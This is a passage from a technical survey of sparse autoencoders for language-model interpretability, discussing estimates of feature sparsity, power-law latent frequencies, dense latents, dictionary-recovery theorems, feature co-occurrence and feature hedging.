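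Results from Peng and colleagues suggest the same. As their SAEs grew, latents for general features such as "starts with *a*" got worse and then recovered. The dip disappeared when they raised the L0 of the smaller SAEs from 32 or 64 to 128, so the lower values were probably too restrictive.

If k is around 200 in Gemma-2-2b, it is about four times √n and more than 30 times √n/ln n. The true number could be higher, because the metric depends on how many latents the SAE has. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an SAE only 25 latents for the 50 toy features, the best L0 was about 7.6, which is the average number of active features among the 25 most common. If Gemma has more than 32,768 atoms, the estimate from the elbow similarly leaves out the rarer ones that are active.

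### Other ways to estimate k

The earlier paper *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (Deng, Tao and Benton, 2023) measured sparsity more directly, by fitting sparse dictionaries to activations. It tested several ways of counting the active atoms on synthetic data where the true number was known. Counting the nonzero coefficients overestimated the number, and dividing the sum of the coefficients by the largest one worked better. This measure gives weak features less weight, so it is usually smaller than k. For the tennis headline, with coefficients 3 and 2, it is 5/3 rather than 2.

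This measure and a related one based on the training loss were accurate up to a k of about 20, and then levelled off. By the loss-based measure, the token embeddings of several small models (the vectors for single tokens before the first layer) fell within the accurate range and were much sparser than random Gaussian data. This supports sparsity at the input of a model. Because the measures level off, they can't distinguish a k of 50 from a k of 200 in later layers.

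Reconstruction error might seem to offer a simpler test. If every activation were a sum of exactly 50 atoms and the SAE had found them, the error would fall until L0 reached 50 and then stay flat. Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, report errors for TopK SAEs with 12,288 latents on GPT-2, where n = 768. These are their results for layer 6:

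| L0 | Normalised squared error |
|---|---|
| 32 | 0.065 |
| 64 | 0.051 |
| 128 | 0.039 |
| 256 | 0.026 |
| 512 | 0.009 |
| 1,024 | 0.0002 |

The curve has no bend near 50 or 200. Each doubling of L0 removes a larger share of the remaining error, and the error almost vanishes between 512 and 1,024. That range includes n, and an SAE can rebuild any vector from n independent directions. The drop therefore reflects the dimension of the space and isn't evidence for a particular k. The curve doesn't rule out a particular k either, because any bend would be spread over a range of L0 if k differed between tokens, many coefficients were weak, or the SAE lacked some atoms.

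Lee and colleagues proposed a way to choose the number of latents for each sample. If atoms are nearly perpendicular, the length of an activation is close to the length of its coefficient vector, so their SAE adds latents, strongest first, until the two lengths match. An extra loss term encourages this match. With the recommended weight on that term, L0 on GPT-2 was 2,037 to 2,104 in the three layers they tested. This is more than n, so the result is not sparse in any useful sense. L0 is also sensitive to the weight, and changing it in layer 6 moved L0 from 315 to 2,344.

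An activation's length doesn't determine how many features are active. One coefficient of 10 gives the same length as a hundred coefficients of 1. Lee and colleagues show that the squared length approximates the number of active features if every active coefficient equals 1, but nobody expects that of a language model. Their error bound also assumes that feature directions overlap far less than 12,288 directions in 768 dimensions must. Any such set includes a pair with a cosine of at least 0.035 in absolute value, and at that overlap the bound allows the coefficient vector to be arbitrarily long.

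Another approach comes from data compression. Ayonrinde and colleagues ask how many bits someone would need to transmit an activation using an SAE. For each active latent, they have to send its strength and which latent it is, so the cost is at most about

L0 × (B + log₂ m′),

where B is the number of bits per strength and m′ is the number of latents. With B = 7, the GPT-2 SAE with an L0 of 65 and 25,000 latents needs about 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 neurons at the same precision takes 5,376. The comparison flatters the SAE, which loses some information (it explains 93% of the variance).

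On this view, the best L0 is the one that gives the shortest description. On images of handwritten digits, Ayonrinde and colleagues found that an intermediate L0 gave the shortest description, with latents that looked like pen strokes. At lower L0 the latents resembled whole digits, and at higher L0 they were small fragments. But the method compares SAEs with the same reconstruction error, and reaching that error with fewer active latents generally takes a larger dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that the method therefore can't pick an L0 for a given number of latents.

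The shortest description may also not use the true atoms. Suppose two features each occur in 20% of samples, independently. An SAE can have one latent for each feature, or three latents that never fire together, for "only the first", "only the second" and "both". The three-latent version has a lower L0 (0.36 instead of 0.40) but needs slightly more bits to record which latents fire (1.51 instead of 1.44), so the shorter description is the one that uses the true atoms. But if the features occurred together in 15% of samples, the three-latent version would need only 1.18 bits and would be the shorter description, even if the language model built its activations from two separate atoms.

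### Is there a single correct k?

These methods mostly estimate one number per layer, or an average. The theory offers some support for a single number. Peng and colleagues prove that if a sufficiently well-behaved dictionary represents every activation exactly with at most k atoms, no other such dictionary can do so with a smaller maximum. The proof requires every combination of k atoms to occur, with varied strengths, but many combinations of concepts surely never occur in text. The theorem's k is also a maximum over all inputs, so it could be far larger than the number of atoms active on a typical input.

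The number of active features probably varies between tokens. Lee and colleagues compared TopK on GPT-2 with BatchTopK, which can use more latents on some tokens than others. At the same average L0, BatchTopK had 2 to 10% less error for every setting up to 256. We would expect this if the number varies, although tokens with longer activation vectors would also get more latents.

*AdaptiveK* (Yao, Zhang and Du, 2025) varies the number of active latents with the complexity of the text. The researchers had GPT-4.1-mini rate each text's complexity, fitted a linear regression to predict the rating from the activation, and used a fixed formula to convert the prediction into a number of latents. On Pythia-160M, this number ranged from 103 to 394, and the SAEs reconstructed activations better than SAEs with a fixed L0. The result supports varying L0, but the range is not an estimate of k, because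 the researchers chose the formula's minimum and maximum.

Sparsity also seems to vary by layer. Deng and colleagues found that activations in four small BERT models were sparsest at the input, less sparse in the middle layers, and sparser again towards the end. Their measure is unreliable for large k, so the trend is more informative than the values.

Even within one layer, a single L0 may not suit all latents. At an L0 of 750 on Gemma, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that some latents were cleaner than at 200 and others more mixed. They suspect that 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others. JumpReLU SAEs, which have a separate cutoff for each latent, did hold up much better at high L0, and their average decoder cosine was lowest at an L0 of around 250 to 300.

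The number also depends on what counts as one feature. If a model arranges the days of the week around a circle, an SAE needs at least two latents for what a person would call one concept. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) studied a vision model, DINOv3, using dictionaries whose units are small subspaces instead of single directions, and found that subspaces with two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions. If language models are similar, 200 active latents might correspond to 50 to 100 active features. But the theorems are about single directions, so grouping latents into subspaces wouldn't bring the activations within the theorems' limits.

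### Would a k above √n prevent recovery?

The atoms could still be identifiable. Wu and Yu (2018) showed that the true dictionary can be a local minimum of a classical dictionary-learning objective for k up to about the inverse square of the coherence. With a coherence near 1/√n, this allows k of order n. The algorithm of Barak and colleagues also works for k well above √n, but it is too slow to use in practice.

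The difficulty is greater for methods that read atoms off with inner products. Suppose 32,768 atoms point in random directions in n = 2,304 dimensions, and k of them are active, each with coefficient 1. An encoder measures the activation along every atom and keeps the readings above ½. The reading for an inactive atom is a sum of k small random overlaps, typically about √(k/n) in size. With k = 20, almost no inactive atoms pass the threshold. With k = 48, about 9 do, and with k = 200, about 1,500 do, far more than the 200 that are active. Raising the threshold removes false readings but also misses more of the true ones. The 2014 test for whether two samples share an atom does even worse, since its typical interference at k = 200 is about 4, compared with a threshold of ½.

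SAEs can still learn good directions under these conditions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used 3,200 random atoms in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active, which is twice √n. That is a larger share of n than 200 active atoms in 2,304 dimensions. A TopK SAE recovered the atoms almost perfectly when they were all equally common. With equal strengths, the simple encoder above would wrongly identify about 420 atoms as active per sample here, so errors in identifying the active atoms don't necessarily prevent an SAE from learning the dictionary.

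But three other SAE designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size) recovered almost none of the atoms from the synthetic data, although they explained 67 to 73% of the variance. The experimenters had set the target L0 to the true value of 20 for all of them.

Nelson and colleagues found a similar dependence on the method in synthetic data with 40 active atoms in 768 dimensions, about 1.4 times √n. After matching, the dictionaries of standard TopK SAEs trained from different seeds had an average cosine of 0.61. An SAE that allowed negative coefficients and refined its estimates over five steps had almost no reconstruction error, and its dictionaries had an average cosine of 0.999. The synthetic coefficients were negative half the time, which put TopK at a disadvantage. On real activations from Pythia-160M, the multistep encoder again had the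 lowest error, but its dictionaries agreed slightly less than those of standard TopK SAEs (0.80 against 0.81).

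## Are rare features used often enough to be recovered?

If k of the m atoms are active in each sample, the average atom is active with probability k/m. Most of the recovery theorems assume that every atom's probability is Θ(k/m), meaning within a constant factor of this average.

Features of text are unlikely to be used this evenly. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, so the tenth most common word appears about a tenth as often as the most common one, and the thousandth about a thousandth as often. This is a power law, in which the frequency of the i-th most common item is proportional to i^(−α), with α about 1. Concept frequencies probably follow similar laws, which is why *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests SAEs on synthetic data, gives its features Zipf-like frequencies by default.

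### How often latents fire

*Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) fitted a Zipf curve to the latent frequencies in public SAEs from Gao and colleagues. For activations the size of GPT-2's (n = 768), the frequency of the i-th most common latent was roughly proportional to 1/(i + 6.8). The curve fit closely for ranks 100 to 20,000 (R² = 0.996), but latents past rank 20,000 fired less often than it predicts.

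Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar pattern in three TopK SAEs on an early layer of Gemma-2-2b, with 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 latents. The fitted power-law exponents were between 1.00 and 1.20 (R² of 0.87 to 0.89), and again the rarest latents fired much less often than the fit predicted. They counted firings over only 100,000 tokens, so they couldn't measure frequencies below about 10⁻⁵. The small sample doesn't explain the shortfall, because under a pure power law with these exponents, even the rarest latent would have fired roughly 20 to 45 times.

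Ayonrinde attributes this to training. A latent that rarely fires gets few updates, so it stays less useful than the others and fires even less, until it stops firing altogether. Alternatively, the atoms themselves may become rare faster than a power law predicts, and the measurements fit both explanations.

To see how badly Zipf-like frequencies violate the Θ(k/m) assumption, take Ayonrinde's curve for an SAE with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 32:

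| Latent | Fires on |
|---|---|
| Most common | 49% of tokens |
| Average (L0 divided by the number of latents) | 0.1% |
| Rarest, if the curve held to the end | 0.012% |

The most common latent is 500 times as common as the average, while the rarest is only about 8 times rarer than average. So the violation comes mostly from the common latents, at least until the extra drop in the tail.

If atoms had these frequencies, the 2014 algorithm of Arora and colleagues would have difficulty recovering the rarer ones. It starts by finding pairs of samples that share an atom. If all atoms were equally frequent, two random samples would share k²/m = 0.03 atoms on average. With the frequencies from the curve, they would share about 2, because the same few common atoms appear in many samples. Most pairs would then share an atom, and knowing which pairs do would help little in identifying the rarer atoms.

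The alternating methods from 2015 should work better, because their update errors scale with the overlap between atoms, which is small. For random directions with n = 768, the overlap is typically about 0.04, so an atom that is active in half of all samples adds an error of only about 0.02. An atom's own rarity makes useful samples less frequent but doesn't bias its update.

### Latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens

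Many SAEs have some *dense* latents, which fire on 10 to 50% of tokens. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether these latents are a flaw of training, as researchers had suspected. They trained an SAE on activations from Gemma 2 2B, deleted the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no dense latents. When they instead deleted the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE still had dense ones. Training for longer didn't reduce the number of dense latents. This is good evidence that the language model's activations contain directions that are in use much of the time.

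Most of the densest latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. An ordinary SAE latent can't be negative, so the SAE needs two of them to represent one direction whose coefficient can have either sign. The underlying direction is therefore used more often than either latent is active.

Some latents are dense for obvious reasons. One group tracks a token's position in its sentence, paragraph or text, which is nearly always relevant to what comes next. Another affects how confident the model is in its predictions. In layer 25, the last one, 21 dense latents promote or suppress next tokens that start with a particular letter. These make up 20% of the layer's dense latents, so the layer has about 100, and on average at least 10 of them are active on each token.

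Other dense latents seem to change their meaning from text to text. One pair in layer 12 tracked "casino facts" and "looking for a buyer" in one passage, and "healthcare" and "press conference" in another. Sun and colleagues pushed activations along the directions of such latents and had a language model judge which latent of the pair the resulting text matched. The model's judgment was uncertain in 2 to 5% of cases when it was given examples from the same passage, and in 53 to 80% when the examples came from other passages. Such a direction could still be an atom in the mathematical sense, but knowing the atom wouldn't be enough to tell what it means in a new text.

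An SAE may find the subspace spanned by the dense atoms without finding the atoms themselves. Dense latents are so often active together that many different sets of directions within their subspace reconstruct the activations equally well. Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents they found, and they suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

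One possible remedy is to handle the dense subspace separately and learn a sparse dictionary for the rest. The deletion experiment suggests this is feasible, but deleting a subspace also removes part of any sparse atom that overlaps with it.

### How much the SAE determines the frequencies

We can't learn anything about the language model from the average frequency of a latent, because it equals L0 divided by the number of latents. Peter and Søgaard increased L0 in proportion to the number of latents, so the average in all three of their SAEs is exactly 1/256.

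The spread of firing rates around the average also depends on the type of SAE. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) compared three types at an L0 of 32. The median latent fired on 0.24% of tokens in an SAE that uses gradients from the language model, 0.43% in a TopK SAE, and 1.10% in an SAE trained end to end.

Ayonrinde's *Feature Choice* SAE even fixes the whole distribution of latent frequencies in advance. It assigns each latent a quota of tokens and activates the latent on the tokens where its reading is highest. Ayonrinde took the quotas from the fitted Zipf curve, and the resulting SAEs preserved the language model's predictions better than ordinary SAEs at the same L0. An SAE can therefore perform well with frequencies chosen in advance, so good performance isn't evidence that the frequencies are those of the atoms.

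Several latents can also split a single feature. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points around a circle and found that the loss kept falling as dozens of latents each covered a shorter arc. If a language model used such a circle on 10% of tokens and 50 latents shared it, each latent would fire much less often than the feature.

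So the measured exponents are not estimates of how common atoms are. The general shape of the distribution is easier to believe, because text has a few very common topics and many rare ones, and because the dense directions survived the experiment by Sun and colleagues. Michaud and colleagues say they don't know the true distribution.

### A proof for unequal frequencies

In *Convergence of alternating minimisation algorithms for dictionary learning*, Ruetz and Schnass (2023) gave what they describe as the first convergence result that doesn't assume features are used about equally often. It covers two popular alternating algorithms, the method of optimal directions and online dictionary learning.

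In the model, each atom i has a parameter p_i, and the parameters add up to k. The model generates a support by making each atom active independently with probability p_i, and redraws the whole set until exactly k atoms are active. The active coefficients then get independent magnitudes between two positive bounds, and random signs.

Discarding results that don't have exactly k atoms changes how often each atom appears. Suppose k = 1 and two atoms have parameters 0.9 and 0.1. The first appears alone with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the second appears alone with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The second atom therefore appears in 1.2% of the remaining results, not 10%. The theorem requires every p_i to be at most 1/6, which keeps the parameters close to the actual frequencies. Many dense latents fire more often than that, but the cap seems to be there to simplify the proof.

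A second, more important condition applies to the matrix whose columns are the atoms, each multiplied by the square root of its frequency. Its spectral norm must be at most about 1/√(log m), which ensures that the atoms in most supports are different enough to tell apart. A matrix's spectral norm is at least the length of its longest column, so no atom can have a frequency above about 1/log m. For m = 32,768, this limit is about 10% if all constants are set to 1, and the theorem's actual constants make it far lower. Atoms as common as the dense latents would therefore violate this condition too.

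For sparse atoms, the condition allows k up to about n/log m if all frequencies are equal and the atoms are spread evenly. With n = 2,304 and m = 32,768, that is about 220, ignoring constants, compared with 48 for √n. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's estimate of around 200 for Gemma-2-2b would just satisfy the condition. However, the theorem requires a good starting dictionary and doesn't guarantee arbitrarily high accuracy.

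The main cost of unequal frequencies is data. If π is the frequency of the rarest atom and δ the desired error, each round needs about

N ≈ log m / (π³δ²)

new samples. The full bound also grows with the fourth power of k. Ruetz and Schnass call the dependence on π too pessimistic and expect that log m / (π^(3/2)δ) would be enough. The table shows both for δ = 0.1 and log m = 10, with everything else set to 1.

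| Frequency of the rarest atom | Samples per round, proved | Samples per round, expected | Occurrences in 10⁹ tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 10¹² | 3 × 10⁶ | 1,000,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10²¹ | 10¹¹ | 1,000 |

Lowering an atom's frequency from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ multiplies the proved bound by 10⁹, to 10²¹ tokens, far more than any text corpus contains. But a billion tokens contain about 1,000 occurrences of the rarer atom, and the 8 billion activations that Bricken and colleagues used would contain about 8,000. That could well be enough to estimate a single direction if the atom appears alongside varied combinations of other atoms. So the proved bound is no reason to think that atoms this rare cannot be recovered.

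The bound also applies to all atoms jointly. If one atom appears only once in 10¹² tokens, the theorem guarantees nothing at any realistic sample size, even for atoms that appear in one of every hundred samples. Ruetz and Schnass leave convergence for most but not all atoms to future work.

### Recovering only the common atoms

Peng and colleagues prove a result of this partial kind, which they call the recovery principle. It applies to an SAE with fewer latents than there are atoms. Order the atoms from most to least common, let p_i be the frequency of the i-th, and let m′ be the number of latents. The *tail mass* T(m′) is the sum of the frequencies of all atoms after the m′-th. The theorem guarantees that the SAE recovers atom i if

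p_i ≥ C · T(m′),

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or m′. "Recovers" means that some latent points in nearly the same direction as the atom and, with a suitable threshold, fires on nearly the same samples.

The theorem makes these assumptions:

- Exactly k atoms are active in each sample, and the SAE also uses at most k latents.
- No sparse combination of atoms, or of latent directions, is much shorter than its coefficient vector (one half of restricted isometry).
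- Strengths lie between 0 and 1, and for any given support, every combination of strengths is about equally likely, up to constant factors.
- For any two atoms, the first appears without the second in at least a fixed fraction of its samples.
- The SAE's loss is within a constant factor of the lowest possible for its size.

Several of these assumptions suit language models better than the classical conditions do. Feature strengths can be positive only, correlated, and arbitrarily weak. However, the last assumption doesn't address whether training finds such an SAE or how much data that requires.

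An SAE that contains the m′ most common atoms makes errors only on samples with a rarer atom, so its average squared error is at most k times the tail mass T(m′). The optimal SAE's error can be no larger. An SAE that has failed to capture atom i makes errors on many of the samples that contain it, which adds roughly a constant times p_i to its average squared error. If p_i is much larger than the tail mass, this error is too far above the optimum to satisfy the last assumption. Most of the proof shows that the SAE can't avoid these errors by using other latents that each cover some of the atom's samples.

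For a power law p_i = c · i^(−α) with α above 1 and a very large number of atoms, the tail mass is about

T(m′) ≈ c · m′^(1−α) / (α − 1).

Putting this into the condition and solving for i gives

i ≤ ((α − 1)/C)^(1/α) · m′^(1−1/α).

The number of guaranteed atoms therefore grows more slowly than the number of latents, m′. It grows as the square root of m′ when the exponent is 2, and as the sixth root when the exponent is 1.2. In the second case, doubling the number of guaranteed atoms takes 64 times as many latents.

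When the exponent is 1, the tail mass is about c · ln(m/m′), and the condition becomes i ≤ 1/(C · ln(m/m′)). If there are ten times as many atoms as latents and C = 1, this gives i ≤ 0.43, so the theorem doesn't guarantee recovery of even the most common atom (i = 1). To guarantee recovery of the 100 most common atoms, the SAE would need 99% as many latents as there are atoms. The condition is even harder to meet when the exponent is below 1, because the rare atoms together increasingly outweigh the common ones as m grows.

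The next table applies these formulas to 131,072 latents, the largest size that Peng and colleagues trained, with C = 1.

| Exponent | Guaranteed atoms |
|---|---|
| 2 | 362 |
| 1.5 | 32 |
| 1.2 | 1 |
| 1 (ten times as many atoms as latents) | 0 |

The exponents measured in SAEs, 1.00 to 1.20, are in the range where the theorem guarantees almost nothing. The guarantee improves if the frequencies of atoms really do drop faster than a power law at the rare end, because the tail mass is then smaller, but not if the apparent drop comes from undertrained latents.

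Following the constants through the proof gives a C above 10¹⁵ for k = 8, and C grows at least exponentially with k. No realistic distribution satisfies the condition with a constant this large, so the theorem is useful for the pattern it describes but not for its numerical values.

There is good reason to think the pattern holds more widely. In a simple model by Michaud and colleagues, all features are perpendicular and each latent represents only one of them. Adding a latent for a feature then lowers the loss in proportion to that feature's frequency, so the best SAE with m′ latents represents the m′ most common features. This is true for any exponent, including those below 1. The model excludes mixing, where one latent combines several atoms, and the possibility of mixing makes the theorem of Peng and colleagues hard to prove. In their simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share of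 the atoms than the theorem guarantees. On real embeddings, common latents were much more likely than rare ones to reappear in all larger SAEs.

If an SAE can keep lowering its loss by adding latents to a common circular feature, it may do that before it learns rarer features. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, an SAE with 100 million latents used so many on a single feature of this kind that it found only 3 million features. They don't know whether this happens in language models. When they also varied the points' distance from the centre of the circle, the SAEs soon stopped benefiting from extra latents.

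Suppose a model has 10 million atoms whose frequencies follow a power law with an exponent of 1. An SAE that perfectly recovered the 131,072 most common atoms would still miss more than a quarter of those active in a typical sample.

Which atoms are rare depends on the training text. Peng and colleagues trained on about 90 million embeddings of questions, answers and passages, and used each one more than 20 times on average. An atom with a frequency of 10⁻⁶ occurs in only about 90 of those texts, and repeating them adds no new examples. In a corpus focused on the atom's subject, the same atom might occur in one text in a thousand. The theorem's frequencies are those of the training data, so an SAE trained on that corpus could recover an atom that a much larger general-purpose SAE misses.

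## Do features occur independently of one another?

The recovery theorems also limit how often atoms are active together. For two atoms i and j, the *dependence ratio* is

Pr[i and j active] / (Pr[i active] · Pr[j active]).

One measure of dependence between two atoms is the fraction of samples in which both are active, divided by the product of the fractions in which each is active. This ratio is 1 if the atoms occur independently, above 1 if they tend to occur together, and 0 if they never occur together. If each atom is active in 1% of samples and both are active in 0.5%, the ratio is 50. The ratio can't exceed 100 at that frequency, but it can for rarer atoms.

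For triples of atoms, the main 2014 theorem of Arora and colleagues requires the corresponding ratio to be at most a constant. Their second theorem allows the ratio to grow with n, but more slowly than n^(1/4), which is about 7 for Gemma-2-2b. Both theorems set only upper limits, so they allow features that never occur together.

Topics alone can produce large ratios. Suppose a fraction t of all text is about tennis, and some features occur only in that text, where they are independent of each other. If two of them appear in fractions a and b of the tennis text, their ratio is tab/(ta · tb) = 1/t. For three features it is 1/t². A topic that makes up 1% of all text gives a ratio of 100 for pairs and 10,000 for triples. Even a topic that makes up a third of all text gives 9 for triples. The theorems' constants are unknown, so 9 might be acceptable, but 10,000 is hard to reconcile with either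 theorem.

### Dependence in the text

Some dependence is already present in the text itself. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, recorded which of 10,000 common words appear in each stretch of 20 lines or paragraphs of Wikipedia text. The correlations between month names followed the cycle of the calendar, and seasonal words such as "Christmas" tended to appear with the matching months.

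These correlations can affect how a network stores features. Prieto and colleagues trained small networks to compress the word lists. When the networks had few dimensions, or when training penalised large weights, words that occur together got overlapping directions, so "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". This interference carries useful information, whereas the recovery theorems treat it as an error that has to stay small.

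In some of Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, correlated features merged into a single feature. If a language model also merges correlated features, no method can recover them as separate atoms from its activations.

### Co-occurrence among SAE latents

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, grouped the latents of an SAE for Gemma-2-2b by how often they fired in the same block of 256 tokens. With two groups, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three groups, the English latents split into one group for dialogue and short messages and another for scientific papers. A latent's decoder direction also predicted its group far better than chance.

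This is good evidence of dependence by topic, but the counts don't give dependence ratios for single activations. The SAE had about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 41, so an average latent fires on 0.25% of tokens. If its firings were spread evenly, it would appear in almost half of all blocks, so two latents can easily share many blocks without ever firing on the same token.

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom counted how often pairs of SAE latents fired on the same token in GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2b. They compared this with the product of the two latents' separate rates, which is the rate expected if the latents were independent. The observed rates were more spread out than the expected ones. Many pairs fired together much less often than expected, and some more often. In both models, co-occurrence above the expected rate became less common as the SAEs got larger.

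The low rates are hard to interpret when latents rarely fire. The largest GPT-2 SAE had 49,152 latents, of which about 30 were active per token. Even two independent latents of average frequency would fire together less than once in two million tokens, which is roughly the size of the sample. A count of zero is therefore weak evidence that two such latents exclude each other.

Clarke and colleagues conclude that most latents are independent and that a small fraction form clusters, but a latent outside all their clusters can still be far from independent. They found the clusters using Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens on which both latents fire divided by the number on which at least one does. They then removed weak links until no cluster had more than 200 latents. Two latents that each fire on 1% of tokens, and together on 0.1%, have a Jaccard similarity of only 0.05, even though they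 fire together ten times as often as they would if they were independent.

One cluster of latents in Gemma-2-2b fires on the word "of" in expressions of quantity. Its latents for "some of" and "all of" fire together on intermediate expressions, with the "some of" latent stronger on "many of" and the "all of" latent stronger on "almost all of". In GPT-2, latents for different uses of "how" fire together when the sentence is ambiguous. In such cases, two active latents may represent one intermediate value instead of two features that happen to coincide.

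### Dependence that comes from the SAE

An SAE can produce mutually exclusive latents even if the language model has no mutually exclusive features. Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens belong to the opposite pairs that Sun and colleagues found, in which two latents point in opposite directions along the same line. Two independent latents this common would fire together on at least 9% of tokens. Opposite latents should rarely fire together, because a high reading for one means a low reading for the other.

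An SAE can also make latents co-occur. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) found that each SAE feature corresponded to at most one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. If several of these features fire on the same token, their co-occurrence is not evidence that the concept depends on other concepts. In a comment on the post *Broken Latents*, Clarke suggests that latents may also co-occur because a general latent and a specific one split the activation strength between them. This could help explain why co-occurrence depends on SAE size.

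Limiting the number of active latents has a much smaller effect. If an SAE activated exactly 32 latents at random for each token, the dependence ratio would be 0.97 instead of 1.

These effects make the ratios measured between latents unreliable estimates of the ratios between atoms. Topic-related dependence is harder to attribute to the SAE, because it also appears in word counts.

The harm from dependence also varies with the angle between the features' directions. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, measure the interaction between two latents as the product of three numbers: the cosine between their directions, how often both fire, and the average product of their strengths when they do. The interaction is therefore zero if the latents never fire together or if their directions are perpendicular. The update error in the 2015 theorem of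 Arora and colleagues similarly multiplies a co-occurrence probability by an overlap.

Costa and Tolooshams also show how an SAE's design can distort correlated features. They analyse an SAE that has no bias and uses the same unit-length directions for encoding and decoding. If it estimates coefficients optimally, any latents that fire together with sufficiently varied strengths must be perpendicular. Such an SAE couldn't correctly represent "December" and "Christmas" if the language model stores them along overlapping directions. A bias or a separate encoder loosens this constraint, and most SAEs have both. In SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, the more restricted designs reduced the overlap between latents that fire together.

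### Feature hedging

Correlation causes a different problem when an SAE has fewer latents than there are features. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, showed this with two perpendicular features of strength 1 and an SAE with a single latent. The first feature was active in 25% of samples, and they varied how the second depended on it.

| Relation | Chance of the second feature when the first is active | Chance when it is inactive | Dependence ratio | What the latent learned |
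|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | 1 | The first feature |
| Positive correlation | 20% | 10% | 1.6 | The first feature plus some of the second, if the L1 penalty was weak |
| Negative correlation | 10% | 20% | 0.57 | The first feature minus some of the second |

Squared error rewards this mixing, which the paper calls *feature hedging*. Suppose the latent fires with strength 1 exactly when the first feature is active. Let c be the amount of the second feature in the latent's decoder direction, and let b be the amount in the decoder bias. Along the second feature's direction, the SAE then outputs b + c when the first feature is active and b when it isn't. The best constant guess under squared error is the average, so the optimum is

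b = Pr[second active | first inactive]

c = Pr[second active | first active] − Pr[second active | first inactive].

This gives c = 0.1 for the positive correlation, −0.1 for the negative one, and 0 for independent features. In the independent case, b is 0.2, the same value found in the trained SAE's bias.

Mixing reduces the squared error very little. With the positive correlation, it lowers the average from 0.1094 to 0.1075. But squared error alone doesn't favor an unmixed latent. A strong L1 penalty prevented the positive mixing, because a latent with some of the second feature added also fires when that feature appears alone. It didn't prevent the negative mixing, which causes no extra firing.

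When Chanin and colleagues gave the SAE a second latent, it learned both features perfectly in both correlated cases, even with the weak penalty. The second latent reconstructs the second feature whenever it occurs, so mixing that feature into the first latent no longer lowers the loss. The dependence ratios of 1.6 and 0.57 are also close to 1, well within what a constant limit could allow. The one-latent SAE failed because it had too few latents, whereas the recovery theorems assume that the algorithm learns as many directions as there are atoms. An L0 that is too low can cause similar mixing even when the SAE has enough latents.

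The formula for c can also be written in terms of the dependence ratio R:

c = Pr[second active] · (R − 1) / (1 − Pr[first active]).

Common missing features therefore shift latents the most. A missing feature that occurs on one token in 100,000 and has a ratio of 100 with some latent's feature would shift that latent by only about 0.001. But SAEs probably miss many rare features, and ten thousand like this one, all perpendicular to one another, would together shift the latent by about 0.1.

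To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, added 64 latents to each, and continued training. They also continued training a copy of each SAE without the new latents. If an old latent had mixed in part of a feature that now has its own latent, its decoder direction should change along the new latent's direction. The *hedging degree* measures this change minus the change along 64 random directions.

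On Gemma-2-2b, the hedging degree fell sharply as the SAEs grew from 128 to 65,536 latents, but it never reached zero. In one case, a new latent responded to CSS stylesheet links in web pages. The old latent that lost the most in the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly in such links.

The decline with size and the CSS example both fit the hedging explanation. The nonzero values in the largest SAEs are weaker evidence, because random directions are an imperfect comparison. Language-model activations vary more in some directions than in others. Training is likely to move old latents and place new ones along the directions with more variation, so the two could align even without hedging.

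The synthetic features in *SynthSAEBench* have random correlations, hierarchies and groups in which at most one feature can be active. None of the SAE designs tested on them recovered the features perfectly. But the SAEs had 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, so this doesn't show that correlation would prevent an SAE with enough latents from recovering them.

### Recovery under strong correlation

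*Provable Alternating Gradient Descent for Non-negative Matrix Factorization with Strong Correlations* (Li and Liang, 2017) proves that an alternating algorithm can recover a dictionary even when its atoms are highly correlated. The coefficients must lie between 0 and 1, but the atoms can have negative entries.

Their conditions use the matrix of average products E[x_i x_j]. If coefficients are either 0 or 1, each entry is the probability that atoms i and j are both active. The theorem requires that:

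- the coefficients in a sample add up to at most r;
- E[x_i²] is at most 2κ/m for every atom;
- E[x_i x_j] is at most J/m² for every pair of different atoms;
- the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix is at least κγ/m, for some γ > 0;
- each column of the starting dictionary consists mostly of one atom, with a limited amount of the others mixed in.

For coefficients of 0 or 1, the algorithm recovers the dictionary if

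J ≤ c · κ · m · γ⁴ / r⁵

for some constant c. If r, κ and γ stay fixed as m grows, J can be proportional to m. The probability that two atoms are both active can then be of order 1/m, which is also the order of their separate probabilities. Their dependence ratio can therefore be of order m, the highest possible order for atoms this rare.

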